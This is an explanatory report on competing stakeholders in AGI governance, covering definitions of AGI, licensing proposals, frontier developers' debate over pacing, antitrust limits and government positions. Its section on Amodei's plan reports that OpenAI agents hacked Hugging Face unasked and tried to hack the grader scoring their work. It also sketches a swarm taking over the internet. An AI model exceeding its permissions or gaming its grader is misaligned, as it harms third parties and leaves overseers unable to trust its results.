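# Competing Stakeholders in AGI Governance and the Difficulty of Reaching Consensus

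## Who has a stake in the rules for advanced AI, and what would agreement mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Governing it means deciding who may build such systems, what checks the systems must pass, and who is responsible for any damage they cause. Companies, standards bodies, legislatures and groups of states all make these rules. Most of the rules so far concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time, and the few frontier developers that train them.

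Anyone who can affect the rules for advanced AI, or whom the rules affect, is a stakeholder, including people nobody has consulted. Stakeholders want different things from the rules and often disagree about what the key words mean.

### Why the definitions matter

Researchers have offered dozens of definitions of AGI, and more evidence about what AI can do will not necessarily settle which is right. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes a research team that claimed in 2023 to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. Critics largely agreed with the team about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted. The same paper argues that leading developers each use a definition that suits their own plans. According to *Pathways to AGI* (2026), Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has suggested that some commercial models may already be a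 kind of AGI, since Anthropic's model Claude writes code about as well as the company's best engineers.

The definition of AGI can determine who holds valuable commercial rights. For years, Microsoft was to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the companies' attempts to define that point. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which would be hard to prove in court. The press reported in 2024 that the companies had privately agreed on a more measurable test, under which OpenAI would achieve AGI when it had systems able to earn its early investors their maximum profits, about $100 billion. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that a panel of independent experts would verify any declaration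 of AGI. Six months later OpenAI made its payments to Microsoft "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Willison concluded that the clause was dead, so the companies ended up doing without a definition of AGI.

Legislators cannot do that so easily, because a court has to be able to tell who broke the law. In September 2026, US senator Bernie Sanders and representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. The word generally means AI that surpasses even AGI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). But Sanders and Casar's summary of their plan, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applied it to AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and "match" includes AGI. On the day they announced the ban, OpenAI's president said that the company's new model could qualify as AGI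 (Walker, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). This suggests that the ban could have covered a model that already existed.

The bill also bans systems with any of six "precursor" traits, including the ability to automate AI research. Reason's opinion piece *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the bill's sponsors say today's models can do this. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI. President Trump prefers to call all AI "superintelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake, and the White House's *Lead the World in SI* uses the word the same way. A president and a senator could therefore sign the same statement about superintelligence while agreeing on very little.

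Drafters can avoid the word AGI by regulating something they can measure, such as the computing power used to train a model or a particular dangerous ability. A good reason to regulate by ability is that, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes, a system may be dangerous in cybersecurity or biology well before it meets anyone's definition of AGI. Computing power is easier to measure, but governments have set different thresholds. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" once its training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. South Korea's threshold is higher, so a model that falls between the two faces extra duties in the EU but is outside the Korean category. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that 58 percent of the laws, strategies and guidelines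 it examined contain provisions on general-purpose AI without defining it. Only five of the twenty binding ones include a definition.

### The groups and what they hold

The example used from here on is a rule that would forbid anyone to train a model above a certain size without a licence from a public authority. The Sanders-Casar bill contains something similar. Roll Call reports that the bill would require companies to submit plans to a new federal department before developing advanced AI, and to get the department's approval before releasing it to the public.

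| Group | What a licence could bring | What it could cost | Main source of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Fewer new competitors; the same limits on existing ones | Delay, loss of secrecy, refusal | They build the systems and know most about them |
| Chip and cloud firms | Steadier demand from approved customers | Sales, if customers train fewer large models | They supply the hardware |
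| Open-weight developers, who let anyone download and run their models | An exemption, if their models fall below the limit | Their way of working, if a licence requires control after release | Nobody can recall a model that others have copied |
| States with frontier developers | Knowledge of what companies are building | Ground lost to rival states | Law, police, export controls |
| States without them | Some protection from other countries' accidents | Access to the best models | Votes in international bodies, control of their own markets |
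| Workers | Time to adapt; conditions on how employers use AI | Jobs and better tools that AI might have brought | Strikes, votes, scarce skills |
| Civil society groups | A formal occasion to object | Influence, if the authority listens mostly to applicants | Publicity, expertise, lawsuits |
| Publics | Fewer accidents | Later medicines, dearer services | Votes, purchases, protest |
| Future people | A lower risk of harm that nobody can undo | Benefits that arrive late or never | None |

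The groups overlap, and members of each group disagree. A nurse may fear for her job while her pension fund owns shares in a chip company. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that several employees of leading AI companies had endorsed a bill that would halt much of their employers' work.

The last column also makes power look more secure than it is. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) separates the ability to build AI, the ability to check it and the authority to stop it, and finds that different parties hold each one. Developers build AI and make the decisions. Independent evaluators can warn the public but cannot halt anything, and governments can regulate only inside their own borders. A company can slow itself down but not its competitors. Investors push against slowing down. The paper cites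 an estimate that Anthropic alone signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Commitments that large give suppliers and shareholders a strong reason to resist any rule that leaves the machines idle.

### Why the most affected may count for least

In 1997 three management scholars, Ronald Mitchell, Bradley Agle and Donna Wood, argued that the attention a firm's managers give a claimant, which they called salience, depends on how many of three attributes the managers see in that claimant. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) applies the scheme to the AI supply chain and defines the attributes roughly as follows. Power is the ability to bring about the outcomes one wants. Legitimacy means that the claim is rightful by a society's norms, often with some legal standing behind it. Urgency means that the claim is critical and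 cannot wait.

A claimant with power, legitimacy and urgency gets a hearing immediately. A frontier developer that has applied for a licence has all three, because it has money and expertise, the law entitles it to a decision, and its computers stand idle until the decision comes. A translator whose clients are switching to AI has a legitimate claim, and an urgent one because her rent is due, but she has almost no power over what the licensing authority does. Mitchell, Agle and Wood called claimants like her dependent stakeholders because they need someone more powerful to take up their case. They gave the example of the residents and wildlife of Prince William Sound in Alaska after the Exxon Valdez oil spill in 1989.

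Future people depend on others to an extreme degree. An irreversible mistake would harm them most, and they cannot vote, sue or complain. Other people have to speak for them, and these advocates disagree about what future people would want.

There is some evidence that AI governance follows this pattern. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates the voluntary safety commitments of frontier developers as "failing" on legitimacy, because no democratic body authorised them, and finds that the people affected have no way to contest a decision to release a model. Where a statute applies, regulators and courts have more power over developers. Broader evidence comes from *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025), which sorted more than 950 governance documents by subject. According to CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that took part,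 the loss of economic and cultural value in human work was among the risks that the documents covered least. Public administration, scientific research and national security got the most attention of any sectors, while hotels, restaurants and the arts got among the least. A count of documents does not measure how strong the rules are, and ordinary employment law may already protect a waiter in ways that an AI strategy does not mention.

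The scheme predicts who will get attention, not who deserves it. Urgency in particular affects how quickly a claim gets an answer, but a less urgent claim may be just as good. The attributes can also change. Translators who form a union or win a senator's support gain power without their case becoming any more just.

### Three kinds of conflict over one licence

Suppose a government proposes requiring a licence to train large AI models. One company trained its largest model last year, while another plans to start next month and would have to wait for a licence. Even if their directors agree completely about the dangers of AI and are equally keen to avoid them, the companies will probably disagree about the proposal because it burdens the second more. This is a conflict of interest, which bargaining can often resolve. The government might lower the fee, phase the rule in, or process applications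 faster.

Other disputes would continue even if nobody had money at stake. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, told Cappelletti's readers that on the present path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity". Someone who thinks the chance negligible will see the licence as a waste of time. People also disagree about what effects the rule would have. Trump describes AI as a race in which "whoever wins superintelligence wins". If he is right, a delay at home could be very harmful, and a licence that binds only American companies might do little for safety, since foreign ones would carry on. Delay would do much less harm if the race has no single winner. Evidence could in principle settle such questions, although it may come too late to help.

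Conflicts of value can remain even when people agree on the facts. Suppose two people accept the same forecast that, without the licence, a cure for a common cancer will arrive five years sooner and the chance of an irreversible disaster will rise by one percentage point. One thinks first of the patients and opposes the licence, while the other thinks of everybody who might never be born and supports it. People may also disagree about who is entitled to choose. Casar objects to companies setting limits according to their own tolerance for risk, which he says no other industry may do, while Trump objects to what he calls a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

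Real arguments mix different kinds of disagreement. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, said the bill would stop "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control". This combines a complaint about who decides with a prediction that the machines will be uncontrollable, and someone could accept either without the other. Marcus (2026), a critic of the AI industry who wants a federal AI agency, opposes the bill in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* because its ban is permanent and unilateral. He could accept a pause of several years, until people know more about regulation and about making AI safe. Unlike a permanent ban, a pause leaves room for new evidence, so much of his disagreement with the sponsors may be about whether anything learned later could justify allowing superintelligence.

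It is also hard to tell sincere beliefs from convenient ones. A company that would lose from the licence has a motive to think the risk is small, while a campaign group that raises money by warning of the danger has a motive to think it is large. The employees who backed the bill had a career reason to keep quiet, so it is easier to believe they were sincere, but their forecasts could still be wrong.

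### What would count as agreement

Suppose eleven parties are considering the licence. Seven want it, three dislike it but can live with it, and one firmly opposes it. The licence passes under majority rule. It fails under unanimity, which requires everyone to actively agree, and it would fail even if the lone opponent gave way, because three others do not support it. Consensus requires only that no participant block the decision, so the licence passes if the opponent is willing to step aside.

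Consensus gives each participant a veto, which is most useful to those who are content with things as they are. It also tends to favour mild language. In September 2026 innovation ministers from the G20 group of large economies, including China and the European Union, issued a consensus statement on new technologies. According to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026), they agreed on matters such as pro-innovation policy and workforce development, which few governments would oppose. A majority can adopt something stronger, but it then has to get those who voted against it to comply. A state can use fines and courts to make a company comply, but states have much less power over one another.

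Any of these tests applies only to the parties taking part, so it matters who they are. In a multilateral process only states decide, though they may listen to others. In a multi-stakeholder process companies, civil society, experts and governments all help to shape the decision. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) proposes a system centred on the United Nations and founded on multilateralism, though Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and many universities contributed to the document. Neither arrangement guarantees that the translator will be heard. In a multilateral process she depends on her government to raise her case, and in a multi-stakeholder one she depends on an organisation that can afford to attend the meetings.

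### Where the rules come from

Companies write the rules that take effect soonest, such as internal policies on which tests a model must pass before release. Their executives can adopt these policies, and usually change them, on their own. Standards bodies turn general duties into technical procedures, such as how to test a model for a given weakness. The International Organization for Standardization works by consensus, which it defines as the absence of sustained opposition on important points, not necessarily unanimity. Companies supply many of the experts who draft the standards.

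Legislatures decide by majority, though a bill may also have to pass a second chamber or avoid a president's veto, and regulators then fill in the details. The licence would need legislation, because only the state can punish someone for training a model without a licence. Treaties bind only the states that join them. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, headquartered in China. The United States did not sign, so the agreement places no obligation on it or on the companies it regulates.

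## What do AI companies want, and why do they disagree with one another?

In September 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies began to argue in public about pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities while development continues. None of them wanted to stop development, but they disagreed about whether to slow it, and those who favoured pacing disagreed about who should enforce it.

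### Amodei's plan

The most detailed proposal came from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whose essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mostly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. Amodei feared that this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second reason was an incident at OpenAI. A swarm of the company's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. They also tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work. The damage was small, but Amodei thought that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet through a network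 of hijacked computers.

In 2023, he saw little point in a slowdown because models were too weak to deceive anyone or mount a cyberattack. Studying their faults would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do show such faults, and he believes one or two extra years of work on them could greatly reduce the danger. The extra time would help only if companies used it for safety, so his plan begins with a way to check that they do.

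In the first step, each frontier developer gives independent embedded evaluators access much like an employee's. The evaluators verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. In the second, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law is an obstacle. In the third, democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei thought a ban on narrow uses such as making biological weapons would be the easiest of these agreements to reach, shared testing before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still.

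Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and OpenAI soon followed. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, now had such access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names METR and three other organisations, which publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

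Amodei turned to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes his five principles:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they begin to train a frontier model or to use one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed testers examine every frontier model for dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government can block a release, or even internal training, through a defined administrative process.
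3. Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement. For example, a company might have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.
5. The law limits how fast capabilities advance across the industry. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that this would mean blocking models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

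The last two go well beyond what he asked for in June. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wanted mandatory testing modeled on that of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American air safety regulator, and thought stronger measures might come later.

Anthropic has started to follow some of the principles voluntarily. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making later models more capable. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) says this wait could get longer. Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it has paused the general release of new advanced models. According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), Amodei calls such steps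 experiments, not permanent commitments, and wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The headline of *AI executives want international regulation. They could just slow down themselves* (Reason, 2026) is therefore partly right. A company can slow down alone, but Anthropic has so far accepted only a fraction of the delay it would accept if its competitors had to wait too.

### Supporters who want different referees

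Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft all welcomed Amodei's first essay, but they had different arrangements in mind. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) sets out what each of them said.

Altman said that AI progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", and that the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks. Days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI had called for mandatory national safety requirements, with common tests, incident reporting and shared measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement. It was willing to work with other developers even without the government's help. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that Altman has described to employees three pacing proposals that the industry has discussed, and predicts that OpenAI will struggle to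 pace AI at all, let alone get every frontier developer to agree on how.

Hassabis said the details of Amodei's plan needed work but that its direction was right. He had already proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. He argued that the industry would probably have to fund it, because good testers and large-scale computing are expensive. Musk wrote that "Dario is right", but he doubts that officials without deep technical knowledge can judge whether a model is safe to release. He would give competitors a week or two to examine one another's new models, since they know what problems to look for and have a reason to find them. However, they would also have a reason to exaggerate those problems, and a developer might not want its closest rival inspecting an unreleased product.

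Nadella welcomed both pacing and embedded evaluators, provided that no "handful of entities" controlled the process. He said it must represent other companies, countries and fields, including academia. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, shared the aim of safe development but thought Anthropic was adding to the risks by treating Claude too much like a person.

### The case for leaving it to each company

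Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia reject a coordinated slowdown, although neither says that safety is unimportant. Zuckerberg mainly argues that a company whose agents ignore instructions will lose customers. "People won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them", he wrote in a post quoted in *Mark Zuckerberg says market forces can keep AI safe* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Companies also face "significant liability" if their models do harm. Meta delayed its own agent, Muse, over safety and security concerns without asking anyone else to wait, he noted. Huang thinks that companies should pause if they find their products unsafe and otherwise "run as fast as they can". He sees no need for new laws and doesn't think companies have to choose between speed and safety.

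This is a good argument about faults that customers notice. A business will soon stop paying for an agent that deletes its files. But Hugging Face was the victim of OpenAI's agents, and an agent can please its user while damaging somebody else. Liability is meant to cover such cases by letting the victim sue. It works less well when the damage exceeds what the company could pay, or when nobody can trace it to a particular model. Amodei wants to keep liability and add regulation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability is vital but not enough on its own.

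The two sides also differ over how much one careless company matters. Zuckerberg's example shows that a company can be careful without being forced to. Amodei replies, in effect, that even if most companies behaved perfectly, a single exception would still endanger the public.

### How far does business explain the positions?

| Company | Main AI business | View of a coordinated slowdown | Possible commercial effect |
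|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Access to closed models, which customers can use but not download | Proposed it | Protects a lead, but delays new products |
| OpenAI | Access to closed models | Supports it | A chance to catch up, but delays new products |
| Google DeepMind | Closed models; its parent also sells cloud computing | Supports it, with an industry-funded tester | Much the same as for OpenAI |
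| SpaceXAI | Its own models and data centres | Supports it, with rivals as testers | A chance to catch up, but computers stand idle |
| Microsoft | Cloud computing and software, partly built on others' models | Supports pacing under wider control | Less dependence on the choices of a few developers |
| Meta | Apps and a consumer agent; known for its open-weight Llama models | Opposes it | Outside control over its releases |
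| Nvidia | Chips | Opposes it | Lower sales if customers train fewer large models |

Nvidia's position is the easiest to explain. It sells chips to nearly everyone in the AI race, and Amodei would combine domestic regulation with strict controls on chip exports to China, which could also reduce Nvidia's sales there. Huang may be right that no new laws are needed, but his shareholders would also favor that position.

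The explanation works less well for the companies that build models. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, says that Anthropic is winning the race, and a limit on everyone's progress could preserve its lead. Protecting a lead cannot be why OpenAI and SpaceXAI support a limit. Perhaps they hope to catch up while the leader waits. But if leaders and followers both have a motive to slow down, a company's position in the race does not predict its opinion. Meta also fits the explanation poorly. Zuckerberg says it puts a significant majority of its computing power into serving people rather than racing towards self-improving AI, so limiting the pace of such AI should hold Meta back less than its rivals.

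Financial evidence about the companies' motives is mixed. Karpf objects that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public", and Anthropic's share offering in November raised $81 billion. But OpenAI said it would hold off on going public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. When Anthropic announced its delays, its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading, according to Parekh. Investors may not have expected the delays to cost much, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

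In *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, Cowen (2026) calls it "too cynical" to say that Amodei, Altman and Musk, who are already rich, act only for money. Drawing on a forthcoming history of their rivalry, he suggests that each sincerely believes the others cannot be trusted with very powerful AI and that the world would be best served if his own company won. This would explain why they can agree that AI is dangerous and still disagree about who should control it.

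Commercial interests may strengthen motives like these without being their source. Those interests are easier to see in the details of each proposal. Anthropic's would make much of what the company already does mandatory, and Microsoft's would keep it from depending on rules written by a few developers.

### Would safety rules protect the leaders?

Regulatory capture means shaping regulation to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. Trent (2026) makes the accusation bluntly in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, writing that "frontier" sounds like statesmanship but "functions like a moat". Karpf, who is more careful, believes that Amodei means what he says but objects that the government would be requiring every company to do the testing Anthropic already does, which gives Anthropic an advantage.

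Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators can stay independent. Bank supervisors have influence because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator at Anthropic would sit beside people earning several times as much for similar work, and might well apply for a job there. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. The November essay partly answers this objection by proposing a law that would make evaluators compulsory and let the government block a model. Until such a law passes, evaluators' access depends on the companies' consent.

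The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided which airlines could fly which routes in the United States and did not approve a single new major carrier in 40 years. Amodei takes the FAA as his model, which certifies that aircraft are safe, and his testing requirements do resemble its work. But a limit on how fast the whole industry may advance is closer to what the Board did, because it restrains competition directly, and is harder to defend against the charge of capture.

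Developers of open-weight models have particular reason to worry about Amodei's proposed rules. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares his approach to letting drug companies design an approval process so expensive that no generic drug could reach the market. Since nobody can recall a downloaded model, a regulator may be stricter with open models before release. A waiting period is also hard to enforce once anyone can use the model for research. The rules would spare small developers because they would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, but an open-weight developer would become subject to them just as it became a serious competitor.

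Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that companies did not invent the fear of AI. He argues that their leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that researchers without ties to industry are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, over half of whom saw at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or a similarly lasting loss of power. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the danger is a sales pitch, but it does not answer Karpf, because someone who sincerely fears AI can still prefer rules that suit his own company.

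The content of the proposals is better evidence against capture. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and says obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits. An industry trying to capture its regulator would normally want the opposite on both points. Mowshowitz supports him on both but complains that Anthropic's safety standards are far too low. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks regulation is necessary but would not let Anthropic and OpenAI design it.

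### Disagreement inside the companies

Employees joined this debate before their chief executives took it up in September. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, was already discussing "pacing the frontier" in August, and Mowshowitz connects the phrase with an open letter from employees of frontier developers.

Days before Amodei's first essay, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026) reports that Coxon thought neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, stayed at the company. He publicly put the risk of extinction within ten years above 10 percent, though he considered current models low-risk. People who think the danger is grave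 can therefore disagree about whether working at a frontier developer reduces it.

OpenAI's dispute with its staff was more bitter. On 9 October it announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press gives both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement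 on safety.

The public evidence does not settle which account is right. Either way, the case matters for embedded evaluators because they get much of their information from employees. Employees who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less, even if the company never meant to silence anyone.

On 8 October, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, went further and urged safety-minded staff to quit. Amodei's strategy depends on such people choosing to work at Anthropic. He wants the company to show that careful practices attract talent, so that other companies copy them, and he says he asks new recruits to tell the employers they turned down which practice won them over. Mass departures could also put pressure on a company, but they would remove the people most likely to notice a problem and object.

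### Why competitors cannot simply agree to slow down

Suppose the leading developers agreed to delay their next models by six months. Customers would have fewer new products to choose from, and each company would face less pressure to cut prices. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts generally treat a plain agreement between competitors to limit output much like price-fixing.

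Good intentions are a weak defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a national society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The society argued that bidding would encourage cheap and dangerous work. The court replied that competitors could not decide for themselves that competition was too dangerous, and that anyone who wanted an exemption should ask Congress.

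Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. They may have had different kinds of cooperation in mind. Companies can probably share a method for testing models without an exemption, but a joint limit on the speed of progress is much riskier. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and propose their own structure for safety talks. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reports in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question also opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

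On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The subscribers will have to show that the companies actually agreed, since rivals may express the same opinion or even act alike without conspiring. But a lawsuit is expensive even for a company that wins, and it gives lawyers a reason to keep rival executives from meeting.

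Each company can still lawfully decide on its own to delay, as Anthropic has done. Competitors may also lobby together for a law that slows them all down, because American courts generally protect joint petitions to the government. If Congress passed such a law, they could obey it without making any agreement with one another.

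## What do governments want, and what have their talks produced?

An American law that slowed American AI developers would leave Chinese ones free to carry on, so the American government worries about China in the same way that Anthropic worries about its competitors. Governments therefore talk to one another about AI often. According to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026), 128 delegations raised the subject in the General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, more than mentioned climate change or human rights. Only five had raised it four years earlier.

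The table roughly outlines what governments want. "Middle powers" are countries such as the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and South Korea, which have some AI industry and diplomatic influence but far less than the United States or China. The groupings are approximate, since France belongs to the EU but often acts like a middle power, and developing countries disagree among themselves.

| | Who should make the rules? | Which risks count most? | Access to chips and models | Military use |
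|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National governments, with partners that adopt American technology | Losing the race to China; threats to national security | Sell to partners, restrict China | Avoid international limits |
| China | The UN, alongside a new organisation based in Shanghai | A widening gap between countries; loss of human control | An end to export controls | Human control, in general terms |
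| European Union | Its own law at home; international work based on independent science | Harm to safety and rights; a race to the bottom | Secure supplies through partnerships | Mostly left to member states |
| Middle powers | Summits and small coalitions, as well as the UN | Incidents that begin abroad | Reliable supplies from whoever leads | Few opposed the UN's 2025 resolution |
| Developing countries | The UN, where every state has a vote | Being left behind | Technology transfer, training and money | Few opposed the UN's 2025 resolution |

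### Who should make the rules

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. According to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the Trump administration believes international bodies tend to favour "burdensome regulations" and are increasingly open to Chinese influence. The administration would rather spread American standards by selling American technology. A country that runs its hospitals on American chips and models will probably adopt many American practices for testing and securing them, without a treaty.

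This position is fairly new. In 2019, Trump's first administration endorsed the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. President Biden's administration sponsored a General Assembly resolution on AI and signed a treaty drawn up by the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU.

China wants the UN to be the main forum and warns that AI governance could otherwise become "a game of the club of wealthy nations". CSIS also sees a strategic motive, since rules that need wide international agreement would dilute American influence. But the complaint has a basis. *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) cites a UN advisory body's finding that 118 of the 193 member states, most of them in the Global South, had no part in any of seven major AI governance initiatives. The count dates from 2024 and covers only initiatives outside the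 UN, such as the OECD and G20 principles, so it overstates how excluded these countries are today. China is not one of the 118, as it belongs to the G20 and has signed several of the texts they had no part in.

China has also started its own international body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and President Xi Jinping promoted it that autumn at a summit of Asia-Pacific countries. The United States skipped the leaders' part of that summit. The organisation has 29 founding signatories, fewer than one in six UN members. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for cooperation on innovation, which does not suggest a regulator with the power to refuse licences.

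The United States has a rival project called Pax Silica, an initiative to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). By the end of June 2026 it had 24 signatories, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands. At its June summit, the United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement in favour of AI-driven growth. So the Trump administration does sign international texts on AI, as long as they give no international body authority over American companies.

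The EU already has a binding AI law and supports the UN's work, but it differs from many developing countries over who should sit on the UN's scientific panel. Western governments have generally wanted independent experts chosen on merit, while many governments in the Global South have stressed the right of states to shape the panel. Countries that have rarely had a say in such bodies may reasonably suspect that choosing on merit will mean choosing people trained in a few rich countries. Western governments worry that states, including undemocratic ones, would choose experts who tell them what they want to hear.

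### Which risks count, and who gets the technology

Before its first global meeting on AI governance in July 2026, the UN gathered more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with computers, skills and institutions) first. Most other groups put safety first. Developing countries make up most of the UN's membership, so the governments' ranking probably reflects their priorities more than those of France or Japan.

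Poorer countries understandably give priority to gaining access to AI. The United States has roughly 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15 percent, leaving about 10 percent for all other countries. Some 2.2 billion people are still offline. A health minister in a poor country may accept that advanced AI could one day escape human control but still consider her clinics' lack of any access to AI a more urgent problem. The licence discussed earlier would do little for her unless some of its benefits reached her country.

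The American view of risk has shifted somewhat. In 2025 Kratsios called existential risk (human extinction or permanent collapse) an "ideological fixation". A year later the administration was arranging with China to exchange information about AI incidents, and had set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government early access to frontier models. Its stated concerns are mostly security threats such as cyberattacks, and it still treats losing to China as a major danger in itself.

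That belief shapes American export controls on advanced chips, which are meant to keep China behind. Chinese diplomats attack them as "artificially imposed technological barriers". Developing countries, whose group at the UN often speaks together with China, want technology transfer and help with infrastructure. America's partners worry that supplies could stop. In July 2026 Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, argued that by placing an embargo on Anthropic's latest models, the administration was damaging its own hopes of exporting American AI. A government that plans its public services around foreign models has to consider whether a dispute could cut off its access to them.

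### Military use

The United States voted for a UN resolution on military AI in 2024 and against a similar one in 2025. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the American explanation that the text risked "creating a global governance regime" for a critical technology. Only Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia also voted no. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the government to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how it uses their products, so the administration resists limits from its suppliers as well as from other states.

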